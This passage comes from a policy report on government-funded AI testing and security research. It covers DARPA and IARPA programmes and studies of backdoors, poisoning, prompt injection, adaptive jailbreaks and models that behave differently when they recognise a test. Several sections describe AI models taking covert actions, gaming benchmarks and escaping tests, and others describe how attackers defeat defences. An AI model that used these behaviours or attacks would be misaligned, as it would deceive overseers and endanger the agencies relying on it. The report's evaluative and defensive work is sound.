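AI software has had a much more demanding test in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that it first flew in December 2022. In September 2023, as part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, the software flew practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot, coming as close as 2,000 feet. The X-62A had safety pilots on board, and its flight computers could disengage the software if it exceeded set limits. DARPA said the safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights.

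The flights showed that AI can control a fighter under close supervision, but they are weak evidence that it would be safe without a pilot. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 test flights. Even if all 21 had tested the same software and none had gone wrong, the failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent per flight under the 3/n rule.

Runtime assurance works well when a monitor can measure the danger and a safe alternative exists. A monitor can measure altitude, but no simple program can check whether a truck is an ambulance. For the drone's labels, the best backup may be to show no label and alert the analyst. Safe alternatives are harder to find in combat, because a climb that prevents a crash may expose an aircraft to enemy radar. A cautious monitor can also interrupt so often that the learned controller is of little use.

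### CLARA and CyPhER Forge

DARPA is now trying to design systems from the start to be easier to verify. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes CLARA, a programme to combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which is software that draws conclusions from stated rules and can show each step. DARPA thinks developers now loosely attach reasoning tools to language models and get only weak assurance. CLARA is supposed to integrate learning and reasoning closely enough that systems have the speed and flexibility of machine learning but reach conclusions people can check. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme also seeks mathematical guarantees for AI systems.

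For the drone, a neural network might estimate whether a vehicle carries a red cross, and a reasoning program might apply the rule that no vehicle with a red cross may be labelled a target. Engineers could prove that the program always follows the rule, but the proof would not help if snow covered the cross and the network missed it. DARPA launched CLARA in February 2026, and it is still a set of research aims.

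CyPhER Forge, another DARPA programme from 2026, aims to make trials of aircraft and other complex systems at least ten times faster. The programme's call for proposals, *Cyber Physical Systems Executing in Real Time (CyPhER) Forge* (2026), attributes up to a quarter of an aircraft's development cost and more than half of its development time to flight testing. Crews fly thousands of test points by hand, and engineers use less than 5 per cent of the data.

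The programme would replace some of these flights with a digital twin, a simulation that learns from flight data and estimates its own uncertainty. An AI test agent would use the twin to choose which safe manoeuvre to fly next, based on how much engineers should learn from it. If the twin can predict wing strain to within 1 per cent at one speed but only 15 per cent at another, engineers would learn more from flying at the second speed. After each manoeuvre, the twin would update its predictions and the agent would update its plan.

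DARPA wants contractors to spend 12 months building prototypes and 18 months preparing them for a real aircraft, with work due to start in late 2026. No one has yet shown that the approach can save flights without missing faults. The greatest danger is that the digital twin makes wrong predictions with high confidence, because the agent would then skip the manoeuvres that could expose the error. Engineers could check for this by flying a random sample of the test points that the agent would skip.

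### Why agents do better on benchmarks than at work

Verifiers are of little help with a language-model agent that summarises intelligence, because the model is too large and nobody can state what a correct summary must contain. Agencies therefore rely heavily on benchmarks, which a program can usually score.

Benchmark developers tend to choose tasks that are easy to score, and the scores may leave out much of what users need. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied this problem in 2025 using 18 real programming tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a recent model, wrote code that passed the automatic tests in 38 per cent of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed a sample of the code and found that all of it needed changes before the projects could use it, often because it lacked documentation or proper tests. Newer models write better code, but buyers still need to know what an automatic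 score omits.

The scoring itself may be faulty. In another 2025 study, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would get more than a third of the points on a benchmark for airline customer service. Some tasks asked for things the agent was supposed to refuse, so doing nothing counted as success.

An agent can also reach an acceptable result in an unacceptable way. Suppose it writes a good summary but sends secret search terms to an outside website. A tester who reads only the summary will pass it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) recommends judging the whole sequence of steps, including which tools the agent used and in what order.

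If an expert needs half an hour to check all the steps in one run, checking 30,000 runs takes 15,000 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. Testers can have another language model judge the runs instead, but Richard and colleagues cite evidence that such judges are easy to mislead. Rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the rate at which judges wrongly approved its work by up to 90 per cent. They conclude that model judges are better suited to finding runs that need closer review than to certifying a system.

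### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic task can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. Needham and colleagues showed in 2025 that leading models could often tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have picked out the test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the researchers' human baseline.

Developers reward good behaviour during training, and many training exercises resemble tests. A model may therefore learn to behave well in situations that look like tests without learning to behave equally well elsewhere, even if it has no intent to deceive.

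The 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research found signs of this effect. The researchers trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the model also mentioned more often that it might be under test, and further experiments suggested that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. The improvement in ordinary use could therefore be smaller.

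The 3/n rule does not help if a model always recognises tests, because 30,000 clean runs then show only how it behaves when it detects a test. An agency can make tests harder to recognise by building them from its own past tasks and documents. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in tests with its logs from real work. A large difference would be a warning, although differences between the tasks could also cause it.

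### Testing agents in command and control

In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to search military data continuously and give commanders options. It promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". Richard and colleagues examined whether current methods could support such a promise. They reviewed 240 test practices in 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. They found eight common assumptions that agents can undermine:

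| What testers assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|
| They can sort possible actions into types and test a few of each | Two orders to move a unit look alike, but one leaves the main attack unprotected |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sensors and documents to consult |
| The system's tools and connections stay the same | An ally's system joins the network after approval |
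| Repeated trials are independent | The agent remembers earlier tasks, and one early error affects every later step |
| Results stay valid until someone announces a change | The agent's memory alters its behaviour without a software update |
| The goal stays the same | The agent changes priorities, and nobody can tell whether it has misread its orders |
| Parts that work separately will work together | Supply and strike plans are each sound but assume different troop positions |
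| A person can supervise the system | Recommendations arrive faster than an officer can judge them |

The 3/n rule depends most on the assumptions that trials are independent and that results last. Suppose an agent reads a false report on the third day of a trial and remembers it. Every later summary may contain the same error, so 1,000 summaries could provide little more evidence than one trial. Testers can make the trials independent by clearing the agent's memory each time, but that tests a different system from the one officers will use for weeks without a reset. A better test would run many separate copies of the agent for several weeks each and count each copy as one trial. If 300 copies ran without a serious failure, the rule would give an upper bound of 1 per cent on the chance of a serious failure per deployment.

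Richard and his co-authors inferred most of these problems from how agents and test methods work, without testing any agents. They also could not see any solutions that classified programmes may already have. Their argument is still persuasive where the mechanism is plain, as with memory, but it can't show how often an agent would fail or how large the errors would be.

They think testers can still support narrower claims. An agency might approve an agent to summarise reports on one region, using a fixed list of sources, and block it from sending anything outside the network. Testers would measure how much its summaries vary when it repeats the same task. The approval would expire after, say, 60 days, or sooner if monitoring showed that the agent's behaviour had changed. A named official would decide whether to renew it.

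## Can security tools withstand determined attackers?

A trial without an attacker is a poor guide to how a system will perform against an enemy who searches for its weak points. Security tools can find some weaknesses and stop careless attackers, but published defences have often failed once an attacker knew how they worked and had time to experiment.

### Ways to attack an AI system

The simplest attack changes the model's input without tampering with the model itself. DARPA (2019) gave the example of an altered stop sign that any driver would still recognise, but that a self-driving car's model classified as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The painted tank roof in the drone example works the same way.

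An attacker who can reach the training data may plant a backdoor. Developers take much of their data from the public web and some from outside contractors, so attackers have many places to tamper with it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which every poisoned picture looks normal, so a person checking them one by one would find nothing wrong. Someone with access to the finished model can edit its learned numbers instead of poisoning the data.

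An agent that reads documents is open to prompt injection. Language models are also open to jailbreaks, in which the user gets the model to break its developer's rules. Prompt injection is the bigger worry for the agent that summarises intelligence, because its users are on the agency's side but an adversary may have planted instructions in the documents it reads.

Attackers can also target the supply chain. Anyone can download a public model, add a backdoor and upload it again under a similar name. Insiders need even less effort because they already have access. Reese and colleagues mention reports that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged the training of a model, though most of their insider cases concern alleged theft of code or trade secrets. Theft can lead to other attacks because a thief can search a stolen model for weak points without the owner noticing.

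### TrojAI and the search for backdoors

The intelligence research agency IARPA began its TrojAI programme in 2020 to help organisations that acquire finished models and can't inspect the training data. It paid research teams to build detectors that test models for planted backdoors. In 2022 IARPA expanded the programme to include backdoor removal. Reese and colleagues, who managed the programme or took part in it, published its final report in January 2026.

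NIST tested the detectors in blind rounds. Teams practised on published models, then submitted software that NIST ran offline on models the teams had never seen. NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models for these rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The early rounds used image models. Later rounds added text, malware detection and, in 2024, large language models with up to 9 billion parameters, though these made up only 194 of the total.

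The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's learned numbers, often by comparing them with those of known clean and backdoored models. It is fast, but it becomes much less effective as models grow. Trigger inversion looks for the smallest change that makes a model give every picture the same label. For the drone's model, a program would search for the change that produces "tank", then do the same for "truck", "bus" and "civilian car". If most labels require changes to 2,000 pixels but "civilian car" requires only 30, the program may have found the attacker's yellow square. Trigger inversion needs more computing power than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues considered it arguably more successful.

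False alarms persisted throughout the programme. A detector can mistake a shortcut the model learned by itself, such as associating cows with grass, for a backdoor. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". Detectors also tended to work best in the round their makers had tuned them for, and a technique that worked on images often failed on text until its makers largely reworked it. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team.

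The results for large language models are weaker than they look. In one 2024 round, four teams' detectors perfectly separated clean models from backdoored ones, but the test set contained only 12 models. If six of them were clean, a detector that cleared all six could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 39 per cent. The evaluators later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Performance varied widely and, in the worst case, was about as good as guessing. An unreliable backdoor can still be enough for an attacker with many chances to use it. In an earlier round with smaller question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference to most detectors.

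Removing a backdoor is harder than it sounds because the repair can damage the rest of the model. TrojAI scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

F = [(A₀ − A₁) / A₀] × (C₁ / C₀)

where A is how often the backdoor works, C is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. If a repair cuts the backdoor's success from 95 to 19 per cent and accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, F is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. That is a respectable score, but the attacker's trigger would still work almost one time in five. One promising technique makes a model forget nearly everything by retraining it on random labels, then restores its ordinary skills with a small set of correct examples. Reese and colleagues concluded that nobody can yet be certain of having removed a backdoor completely.

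TrojAI did much of what IARPA first asked of it. It produced working detectors for several kinds of smaller model, public collections of test models, and a fair way to compare methods, but no dependable scanner for the large language models that agencies now want to buy. Reese and colleagues describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for today's largest models, because there are too many possible texts to search and an attacker can use an abstract topic as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

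### What an alarm means to a buyer

If backdoors are rare, most of a detector's alarms will be false, as with the missile launchers in the drone example. Suppose 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of clean models. Among 10,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 with backdoors and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 flagged models, or about 15 per cent, are truly compromised. The general formula is

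P(backdoor, given an alarm) = (s × b) / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

where b is the share of models with backdoors, s is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of clean models that it flags by mistake.

A procurement office that rejected every flagged model would be wrong about five times in six, and it might accuse an honest vendor of sabotage. It should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, which requires trained staff as well as a licence for the detector. If it bought 200 models a year, it would have about 12 alarms to investigate, of which perhaps two would be real. A pass is more informative, because only 10 of the 9,415 models that pass have a backdoor, which lowers the risk from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940.

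A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If it is equally accurate and its errors are independent, about 77 per cent of the models that both detectors flag will have a backdoor. But a natural shortcut that causes a false alarm in one detector may well cause one in another. If the second detector repeats 40 per cent of the first one's false alarms, that share falls to 29 per cent. Either way, an office that acts only when both detectors flag a model will miss 19 backdoors in 100 instead of 10.

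The office may learn more by testing the suspected trigger. If a detector has recovered a small yellow square, testers can add it to 200 new pictures of tanks and count how many the model labels "civilian car". This won't show whether someone planted the weakness. But an enemy could also exploit a weakness that arose naturally, so it may be worth sending the model back for repair even if nobody sabotaged it.

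Nobody knows what proportion of models on the market have backdoors, and the reliability of an alarm depends heavily on it. If 1 in 1,000 models has a backdoor, fewer than 2 per cent of alarms are genuine. If the office has reason to think that one in five models from a particular supplier is compromised, 82 per cent of alarms about that supplier's models would be genuine. Finding out who built a model and who could have altered it may therefore be more useful than a better detector. Among technical improvements, reducing false alarms helps most. If 1 in 100 models has a backdoor, as originally assumed, cutting the false-alarm rate from 5 to 1 per cent would make almost half of all alarms genuine, whereas catching 99 per cent of backdoors instead of 90 would raise the share only from 15 to 17 per cent.

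### GARD's general defences

DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) had a more ambitious goal. Existing defences against altered inputs worked only against particular attacks, and GARD sought defences that worked against broad categories of attack. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, asked for theory, algorithms and better ways to evaluate defences. Intel and Georgia Tech led one team under a four-year contract worth several million dollars.

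DARPA's *GARD*, the programme's web page, lists four resources that anyone can use:

- Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run defences against known attacks, change the scenario and repeat the test.
- The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a software library for attacking and defending models.
- APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well printed patches fool object detectors in the real world.
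- A set of deliberately simple defences from Google Research on which newcomers can practise.

DARPA (2021) acknowledged that researchers had created ART outside the GARD programme, which then developed it further. That was still a sensible use of public money, because free software of this kind needs maintenance and has no customers to pay for it. In the Open Source Initiative's podcast *Episode 6*, GARD's programme manager said he wanted people to have defensive tools before large-scale attacks began. His example was a city full of privately owned self-driving cars, which the military doesn't run but the country would still need to protect.

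DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA had given some of GARD's tools to the Pentagon's AI office and planned to end the programme in the 2024 financial year. Matt Turek of DARPA called GARD's defences state-of-the-art. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, lists the four resources, which shows that its staff know about them but not how often they use them.

GARD produced better ways to test defences, but the general defence that DARPA wanted still does not exist. In its 2026 research guide, DARPA says static defences are insufficient against opponents who keep probing a system. It still wants robustness tests credible enough to support certification decisions.

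### Attackers who adapt

A defence can score well in tests only because nobody has tried hard enough to break it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

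| Type of defence | How it is supposed to work | Result against adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions | Remind the model which text to obey | Success rose from as little as 1 per cent to over 95 per cent for two defences |
| Training on known attacks | Teach the model to resist similar ones | Success rose from 2 to 96 per cent for one defence |
| Filters | Use a second model to screen text | Over 90 per cent for three filters, 71 per cent for a fourth |
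| Hidden checks | Run a test that the attacker doesn't know about | 76 per cent for one defence, and 95 per cent once the attacker knew its design |

The developers had mostly tested their defences against fixed lists of old attacks or general attack programs given little computing time. Nasr and colleagues used programs that tried a text, measured how close it came to succeeding, and revised it. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. In one set of scenarios, the human attackers together beat every defence, while the search program succeeded 69 per cent of the time.

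These attackers had advantages that a real opponent may lack. They had plenty of computing power, and when they attacked filters, their program had access to the filter's confidence score for whether a text was malicious. An opponent who hides an instruction in a document bound for a classified network may never learn whether it worked. The percentages therefore poorly predict how often attacks would succeed against a particular agency. They do show that a near-zero success rate for old attacks is almost no evidence of security. A buyer should ask who tried to break the product, how much they knew about it and how long they spent.

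Researchers have seen the same pattern for a decade in image models, where simple variations on known attacks have regularly broken new defences. Certified robustness is an exception, but only within narrow limits.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute report that an attacker needs about the same number of samples to poison a large language model as models grow. Researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because even 0.1 per cent of a huge collection is a great deal of text.

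Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were meant to create a harmless backdoor that made the model produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents. It worked with 250 for every size of model, even though the largest had trained on over 20 times more clean text than the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

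Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, giving them further training for a particular purpose. The backdoor made these models obey harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, which offers some hope. But the speed varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison, and they could not explain why.

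If these results hold for larger models, defenders will have to search ever more training data for the same number of poisoned documents. Suppose the largest model's training data consisted of 260 million documents of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). An inspector who read a million of them at random would have only about a 60 per cent chance of coming across even one of the 250 poisoned documents, and might not recognise it. DARPA's 2026 guide calls it "likely intractable" to guarantee the integrity of training data on the scale of the internet. DARPA wants researchers to find ways to limit how much any suspect part of the data can influence a model, and to develop more sensitive tests of how the finished model behaves.

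The study has important limits. Its largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones, and producing gibberish is a simpler behaviour than something such as playing down troop movements in a summary. An attacker also still has to get the documents into the data. An agency has more control over fine-tuning. It might use 20,000 of its own reports, and it can record where each came from and who has handled it.

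### Layers of defence and the cost of an attack

Supporters of security tools reply that a defence can be useful without being unbreakable. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, and consider filters a limited but worthwhile layer because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. Reese and colleagues also recommend several layers, including careful choice of data, checks on where a model came from, filters, ordinary computer security and constant monitoring.

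Layered defences help less when an attacker can try many times. Suppose a hidden instruction must get past three filters, each of which stops 70 per cent of attacks. If the filters fail independently, 2.7 per cent of attempts succeed, and an attacker who can try 100 versions has about a 94 per cent chance that at least one gets through. Unless someone monitors blocked attempts, the filters mainly delay him. If the agency notices them and shuts him out after five attempts, his chance falls to about 13 per cent.

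Filters are also unlikely to fail independently. Nasr and colleagues still got past several guardrails at once, probably because similar models miss similar attacks. Layers work better when they differ in kind. If the agency's agent can't send anything outside the network, a hidden instruction may distort a summary but can't leak secrets through the agent. That restriction holds even if every filter fails, and it is often cheaper than another filter.

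A defence can also deter attackers by making an attack cost more than it is worth. A criminal with a 50 per cent chance of making $200,000 will spend $20,000 on an attack, but not $150,000. A hostile intelligence service that values the same access at $50 million will spend either amount. The argument that a defence raises attackers' costs is therefore stronger for commercial products than for the defences that armed forces need most. AI may also make attacks cheaper, as DARPA warns, because an AI attacker can probe a system thousands of times a second. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 showed that such attackers already exist. Nasr and colleagues did not try to measure how much effort an attacker needs to break each defence, so their results don't show whether the defences they broke were worth having.

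### SABER and attacks in the field

Laboratory attacks may also fail on a battlefield. A printed patch that fools a camera at noon from ten metres may do nothing through dust at 500 metres, and an enemy may not know which model a drone uses. DARPA's *SABER* (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) states that nobody had demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the security risks of AI-enabled battlefield systems "remain largely unknown".

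DARPA announced the programme's 24-month, four-stage plan in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). A model red team would attack existing autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises, and develop new techniques between exercises. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a list of answers for bidders, several groups of contractors form the red team, and another group supplies details of the vehicles.

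SABER should mainly show which attacks matter, which GARD and TrojAI could not do because they worked mostly with models rather than complete weapons. If the red team finds that printed patches rarely work in dust but false radio signals often do, the army can spend its money on defending against the false signals. DARPA accepted proposals until May 2025, so the 24-month programme can't finish before mid-2027, and it is too early to judge the whole effort. DARPA hopes to establish a lasting process for testing systems across the department, but another office will have to pay for it.

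### One-off tools or permanent funding?

Security needs permanent funding more than most reliability work does, because attackers keep adapting to published defences. The models also change quickly. IARPA designed TrojAI when image classifiers were the main concern, and by the time the detectors had improved, agencies wanted language models and agents. Reese and colleagues wrote that TrojAI seemed to be ending too soon. They have a professional interest in more research, but their results support that view.

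Permanent funding should pay mainly for people who attack systems. Human attackers beat defences that automated attacks could not, and a procurement office needs somebody to investigate its alarms. Twenty specialists at $300,000 each would cost $6 million a year. They would also need secret collections of test models, and someone has to keep shared software such as ART up to date. Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research is one attempt to create a permanent institution for this work.

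Individual defences are better suited to fixed-term grants. Permanent support for a filter would give its makers a reason to defend it long after attackers had learned to get past it. A funder could instead pay for two years of development, then give the permanent team full details of the design and three months to break it. If the team succeeded, the funder would move the money to a different idea.

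## Which forms of public funding have produced tools that are used?

A publicly funded tool can work and still go unused. The clearest successes are tools that a public body needs for its own tests, or that another office agreed to fund after the original programme ended. Most other cases are hard to judge because funders have kept poor records of what happened to the results.

### What happens when a grant ends

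Suppose a university team spends a $1.5 million grant on building a scanner that finds backdoors in image models. The scanner depends on other free software that changes every few months, so somebody has to keep adapting it. Somebody also has to answer users' questions and add support for new types of model. If this work costs $300,000 a year, five years of upkeep costs as much as building the scanner.

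If eight agencies each save $100,000 a year by using the scanner, they save $800,000 together, so upkeep is well worth paying for. But an agency that paid for it alone would lose $200,000 a year. This is the same problem that left Bob and Sally without a radio station, and it arises even when the state has already paid for the invention.

The budget calendar can delay funding further. The Pentagon normally asks Congress for money months before the financial year begins in October. If the team demonstrates its scanner in September 2027, the request for the 2028 financial year will already be with Congress. A test office that wants to adopt the scanner may have to wait for the 2029 budget, which starts in October 2028. Unless the office finds spare money sooner, the team will go 13 months without pay, and the researcher who wrote the code may take another job.

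Ownership is usually a smaller obstacle than maintenance. American universities can generally keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money, but the government gets a free licence for its own use, which is of little value if the software no longer runs.

### Research programmes with an end date

DARPA and IARPA fund most of their work through programmes that last a few years. At DARPA, a programme manager proposes the problem, chooses the contractors and sets their milestones, which lets one expert try something risky. But programme managers usually leave after three to five years, so a tool may lose its strongest supporter before it is ready.

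DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency has spent more than $2 billion on AI since 2018 through one campaign, AI Next. That total covers many kinds of AI, so it does not measure spending on reliability.

Two finished programmes produced software that a second funder later supported. The Explainable AI programme collected its tools in XAITK, and GARD extended ART, the library for attacking and defending models. The Pentagon's AI office has since paid for a version of ART adapted to military testing and for further work on XAITK's tools for explaining image models. Both efforts were part of a project to give testers across the department a common set of free software. The office evidently thought both tools were worth keeping, but it is unclear how many fielded systems they have helped to test.

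Maintenance alone would not have kept TrojAI's backdoor detectors useful, because they suited smaller models than the ones agencies wanted to check by the end of the programme.

The results of Assured Autonomy are harder to track because aerospace companies did much of the work. Collins Aerospace or Boeing could use the methods in a product without publishing anything about it, so a dead website would be weak evidence that the programme failed.

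Newer programmes try to make their results easier to share. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* reports that DARPA expects participants in CLARA to produce open-source software, which anyone may use and change. Another office can then take over the code without negotiating for it, but the office still needs money and programmers.

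### University grants

The Pentagon's main grants for large university teams come from the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI). The research offices of the army, navy and air force choose the subjects, and expert reviewers choose the teams. ExecutiveGov reports that for the 2026 financial year, reviewers screened 451 short papers, requested 74 full proposals and selected 20 teams, which will share $150 million. Most of the awards are unrelated to AI.

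SOLIR, a $7.5 million project led by Rutgers University, aims to combine machine learning with logical rules, much as CLARA does. The team will write open-source software to demonstrate its algorithms and try them on examples such as autonomous systems and emergency response, according to *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026). Software of this kind shows that an idea works, but a test wing would also need a manual, a stable version, and technical support.

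MURI's five-year awards suit basic research because they let a team follow a surprising result. ExecutiveGov credits the programme, which began in 1985, with advances in fuel cells, X-ray imaging and the printing of tiny patterns on surfaces. These advances show that defence grants to universities can lead to useful technology, but none is a tool for testing AI. They also suggest that it may not be possible to judge SOLIR fairly until well after 2031.

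Other university awards mainly fund people and facilities. HBCU Gameday's *North Carolina A&T receives huge grant from Dept. of War* (2026) describes a five-year, $10 million award for three areas, which are trustworthy AI and cyber defence, AI-enabled autonomy, and quantum computing. An equal split would give trustworthy AI and cyber defence about $670,000 a year. The university also plans to expand its capacity for classified research. This could matter more than any single piece of software it writes, because many academics who build test tools can't see the data that agencies would use them on.

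Civilian departments fund some of this work for the critical systems they oversee. *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI Behind America's* (University of Arkansas News, August 2026) announced an Energy Department grant for research to protect AI that detects faults and classifies unusual events on the electricity grid. Grid operators have a clear interest in the result, but they may need a vendor to turn the research into a tool their engineers can install.

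### Prizes

With a prize, the funder defines the problem and contestants decide how to solve it. The funder needs a test that can identify the winner. Such a test is possible for a backdoor scanner, because the organisers can plant backdoors in 100 models and count how many each scanner finds. A test is much harder to design for a tool meant to help analysts trust a system to the right degree.

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, is the best-known recent example. Contestants built AI systems that found and repaired flaws in ordinary software, including software that critical infrastructure depends on. The winners received $4 million, and DARPA had already given each of the seven finalists $2 million after an earlier round. Paying for promising attempts as well as for success helped small teams that couldn't afford to compete and receive nothing.

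The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge agreed to release their systems as open source. DARPA set aside another $1.4 million to help teams get them into real use, acknowledging that winning a contest doesn't by itself lead to adoption. The challenge was about using AI to secure software, so it provides little evidence of how well a prize would produce tools for testing AI.

Breaking Defense reported that the White House also used its 2025 AI Action Plan to ask several departments to coordinate smaller contests called AI hackathons, short events at which outside experts look for weaknesses in a system. Hackathons are an inexpensive way to find faults, but the experts who find them do not normally stay to maintain tools that look for the same faults in the next version.

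### How AI Forge works

AI Forge combines university grants with an industry consortium. It began as one sentence in the AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025 after receiving more than 10,000 public comments (House Science Committee, 2026). The sentence called for DARPA to lead a technology programme with the National Science Foundation and NIST's AI centre, now called CAISI. The plan's rationale was that a model is hard to use where lives are at stake if experts can't explain its output.

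At their January 2026 workshop, frontier developers and government agencies agreed on the problems to study. DARPA published the resulting 15 challenges on 1 June, five each for interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. The interpretability challenges range from finding the internal causes of a decision to checking scientific results that no human expert could produce. The control challenges are about keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set. The robustness challenges include poisoned training data, groups of agents in which an enemy controls one member, and models that keep learning while in service.

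GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, from the company that runs the programme's website, lists nine challenges for the second cycle and adds a fourth area, AI assurance. One of the assurance challenges is to verify scientific results beyond human expertise, a challenge that the first list placed under interpretability. The other is to keep the evidence for trusting a system up to date as its mission and conditions change.

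Groups of agents no longer have their own heading, although teams may be able to study them under broader ones. When the Action Plan appeared, Joe O'Brien of IAPS, an AI policy think tank, specifically asked for work on interactions between agents, particularly where industry neglected it. His request looked well judged a year later, after the attack on Hugging Face.

DARPA intends to revise the list every six months, which should keep AI Forge from finishing with tools for older models, as TrojAI did. The revisions also create a smaller problem, because a project lasts 12 months. The list may change twice before a team finishes, and by then the agency that wanted the answer may be interested in something else.

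A nonprofit, Riverside Research, runs the competition and handles the contracts. According to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, a university submits a five-page proposal, and the programme's Governing Council chooses which teams may present their ideas and which of those receive money. The lead researcher must spend at least a fifth of their time on the project. Each university can submit only one proposal per cycle, on one challenge. This rule spreads opportunities among smaller universities, but Carnegie Mellon or MIT may have several strong teams and can enter only one.

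In its request for information *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected to make several awards each year, each worth $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first cycle had a limit of $1.5 million per project, including salaries and overheads. Computing does not count towards the limit, which matters because work on frontier models can be expensive.

The official total is $40 million, according to a Department of War announcement reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Research Talent Exchange With DOE's Genesis Mission* gives the same figure and dates the announcement to 8 October 2026. The department did not say how many years the money covers. The full amount would pay for 26 projects at the first-cycle limit. By comparison, MyChesCo's *Department of War Commits $1.5 Billion to AI Research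 Initiative* reports that the department expects to provide more than $1.5 billion over two years for AI-assisted science under a White House initiative.

Interest among universities was strong. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its request, and the forum's website reported 129 participating institutions. But DARPA's programme page lists no awards. GovSignals reports that the first cycle has closed to applicants, and its website showed no active projects or published results. These sources don't rule out later awards, but it is too early to credit the programme with any tools.

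### Who will own and maintain AI Forge's tools?

AI Forge encourages teams to publish their work under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell the software. This fits Arrow's argument against charging for finished research better than Kraprayoon's proposed consortium does, because companies in the consortium would keep the commercial rights. Teams must also disclose any earlier inventions their work relies on, so that an agency doesn't adopt a free tool and then find that an essential part needs a paid licence.

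The arrangements for upkeep are much weaker. The published process ends with a demonstration to the Governing Council and includes no stage where a test office takes over the software. Many agencies sponsor the programme, including the armed services, so one of them could take over the software. But a sponsor that likes a demonstration may still have no budget to support the tool.

The rules also bar national laboratories and university-affiliated research centres, which do long-term technical work for the government, from joining the projects. In its June request, DARPA had asked universities about their links with such centres because the centres could supply engineers for demanding AI work. Excluding the laboratories and centres leaves more of the money for academic research, but the projects lose access to the secure facilities and permanent staff that a finished tool needs.

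The companies have models and computing power that universities can't afford. DARPA tells them that joining will let them "help shape the verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. A company that helps design a test may prefer one that its models can pass, even if it acts in good faith. The Governing Council could reduce this risk by letting the agencies that will rely on the results choose the benchmarks.

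The Department of War's recent agreement with In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit investor that works with the CIA, deals with the handover more directly. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, IQT Partner to Speed Up Commercial Tech Transition*, In-Q-Tel will look for promising commercial products, and the department will find a sponsor for those that pass its checks and a way to bring them into use. The department will judge the first year by whether commands try the products in the field. This approach suits products that are nearly finished. AI Forge could borrow part of it by naming a test office for each project at the start and asking that office to try the software before the last payment.

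### British institutes and programmes

The UK AI Security Institute employs its own researchers and test engineers, who choose many of the problems they work on from those they encounter while testing frontier models. The institute built Inspect this way. Inspect is a free program for writing and running tests of language models and agents. Because the staff use it in their own work, they have a strong reason to fix its faults.

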